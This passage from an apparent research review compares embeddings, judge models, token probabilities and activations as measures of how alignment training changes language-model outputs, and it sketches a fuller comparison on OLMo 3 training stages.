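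This is an easy case for embeddings. A response with a new idea usually mentions different things in different words, and encoders are good at detecting a change of subject. They are often bad at distinguishing two answers that take opposite sides on the same subject, but this case doesn't require that. The changes were also large, and Chen and colleagues had selected the prompts to produce them.

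Even so, the size of the difference depended on the measure. When Chen and colleagues compared SEPO with a rival method, GEPA, at equal quality, SEPO's responses on one dataset were 38% more diverse according to the judge. They were also more diverse by the embedding measure, but that difference wasn't statistically significant. Cheng and colleagues' encoders and model judge also gave results in the same direction but of different sizes.

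Novelty and quality also ranked the methods differently. Verbalized sampling, in which a model lists several possible responses with a probability for each, had the highest novelty (3.67) and the lowest quality (2.35). Judged only by distance from the ordinary responses, it would look like the most successful method, even though its answers had become much worse.

### Comparisons still missing

None of these studies applies all four measurement spaces to the same models before and after alignment training. Chen and colleagues came close by using token probabilities, embeddings and judgments, but they changed only the prompts. Shenfeld and colleagues compared token probabilities with task results, and *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* compared token probabilities with toxicity scores. Elcock and colleagues, Kaplan and the trait-space researchers compared activations with scored behavior.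 Helm and colleagues used embeddings to predict toxicity and bias, but their 58 models mixed base models, fine-tunes and merges.

A fuller comparison looks feasible with open models such as OLMo 3. Qiu and colleagues have already compared its versions after SFT, DPO and RLVR. A tester with the weights could compute KL and trait readings on the same prompts, then embed the responses and have human raters or a judge model label their stance, refusals and warnings. Each training stage would need several random seeds and a control trained on neutral data. Otherwise, a disagreement between two measures might only reflect differences between training runs.
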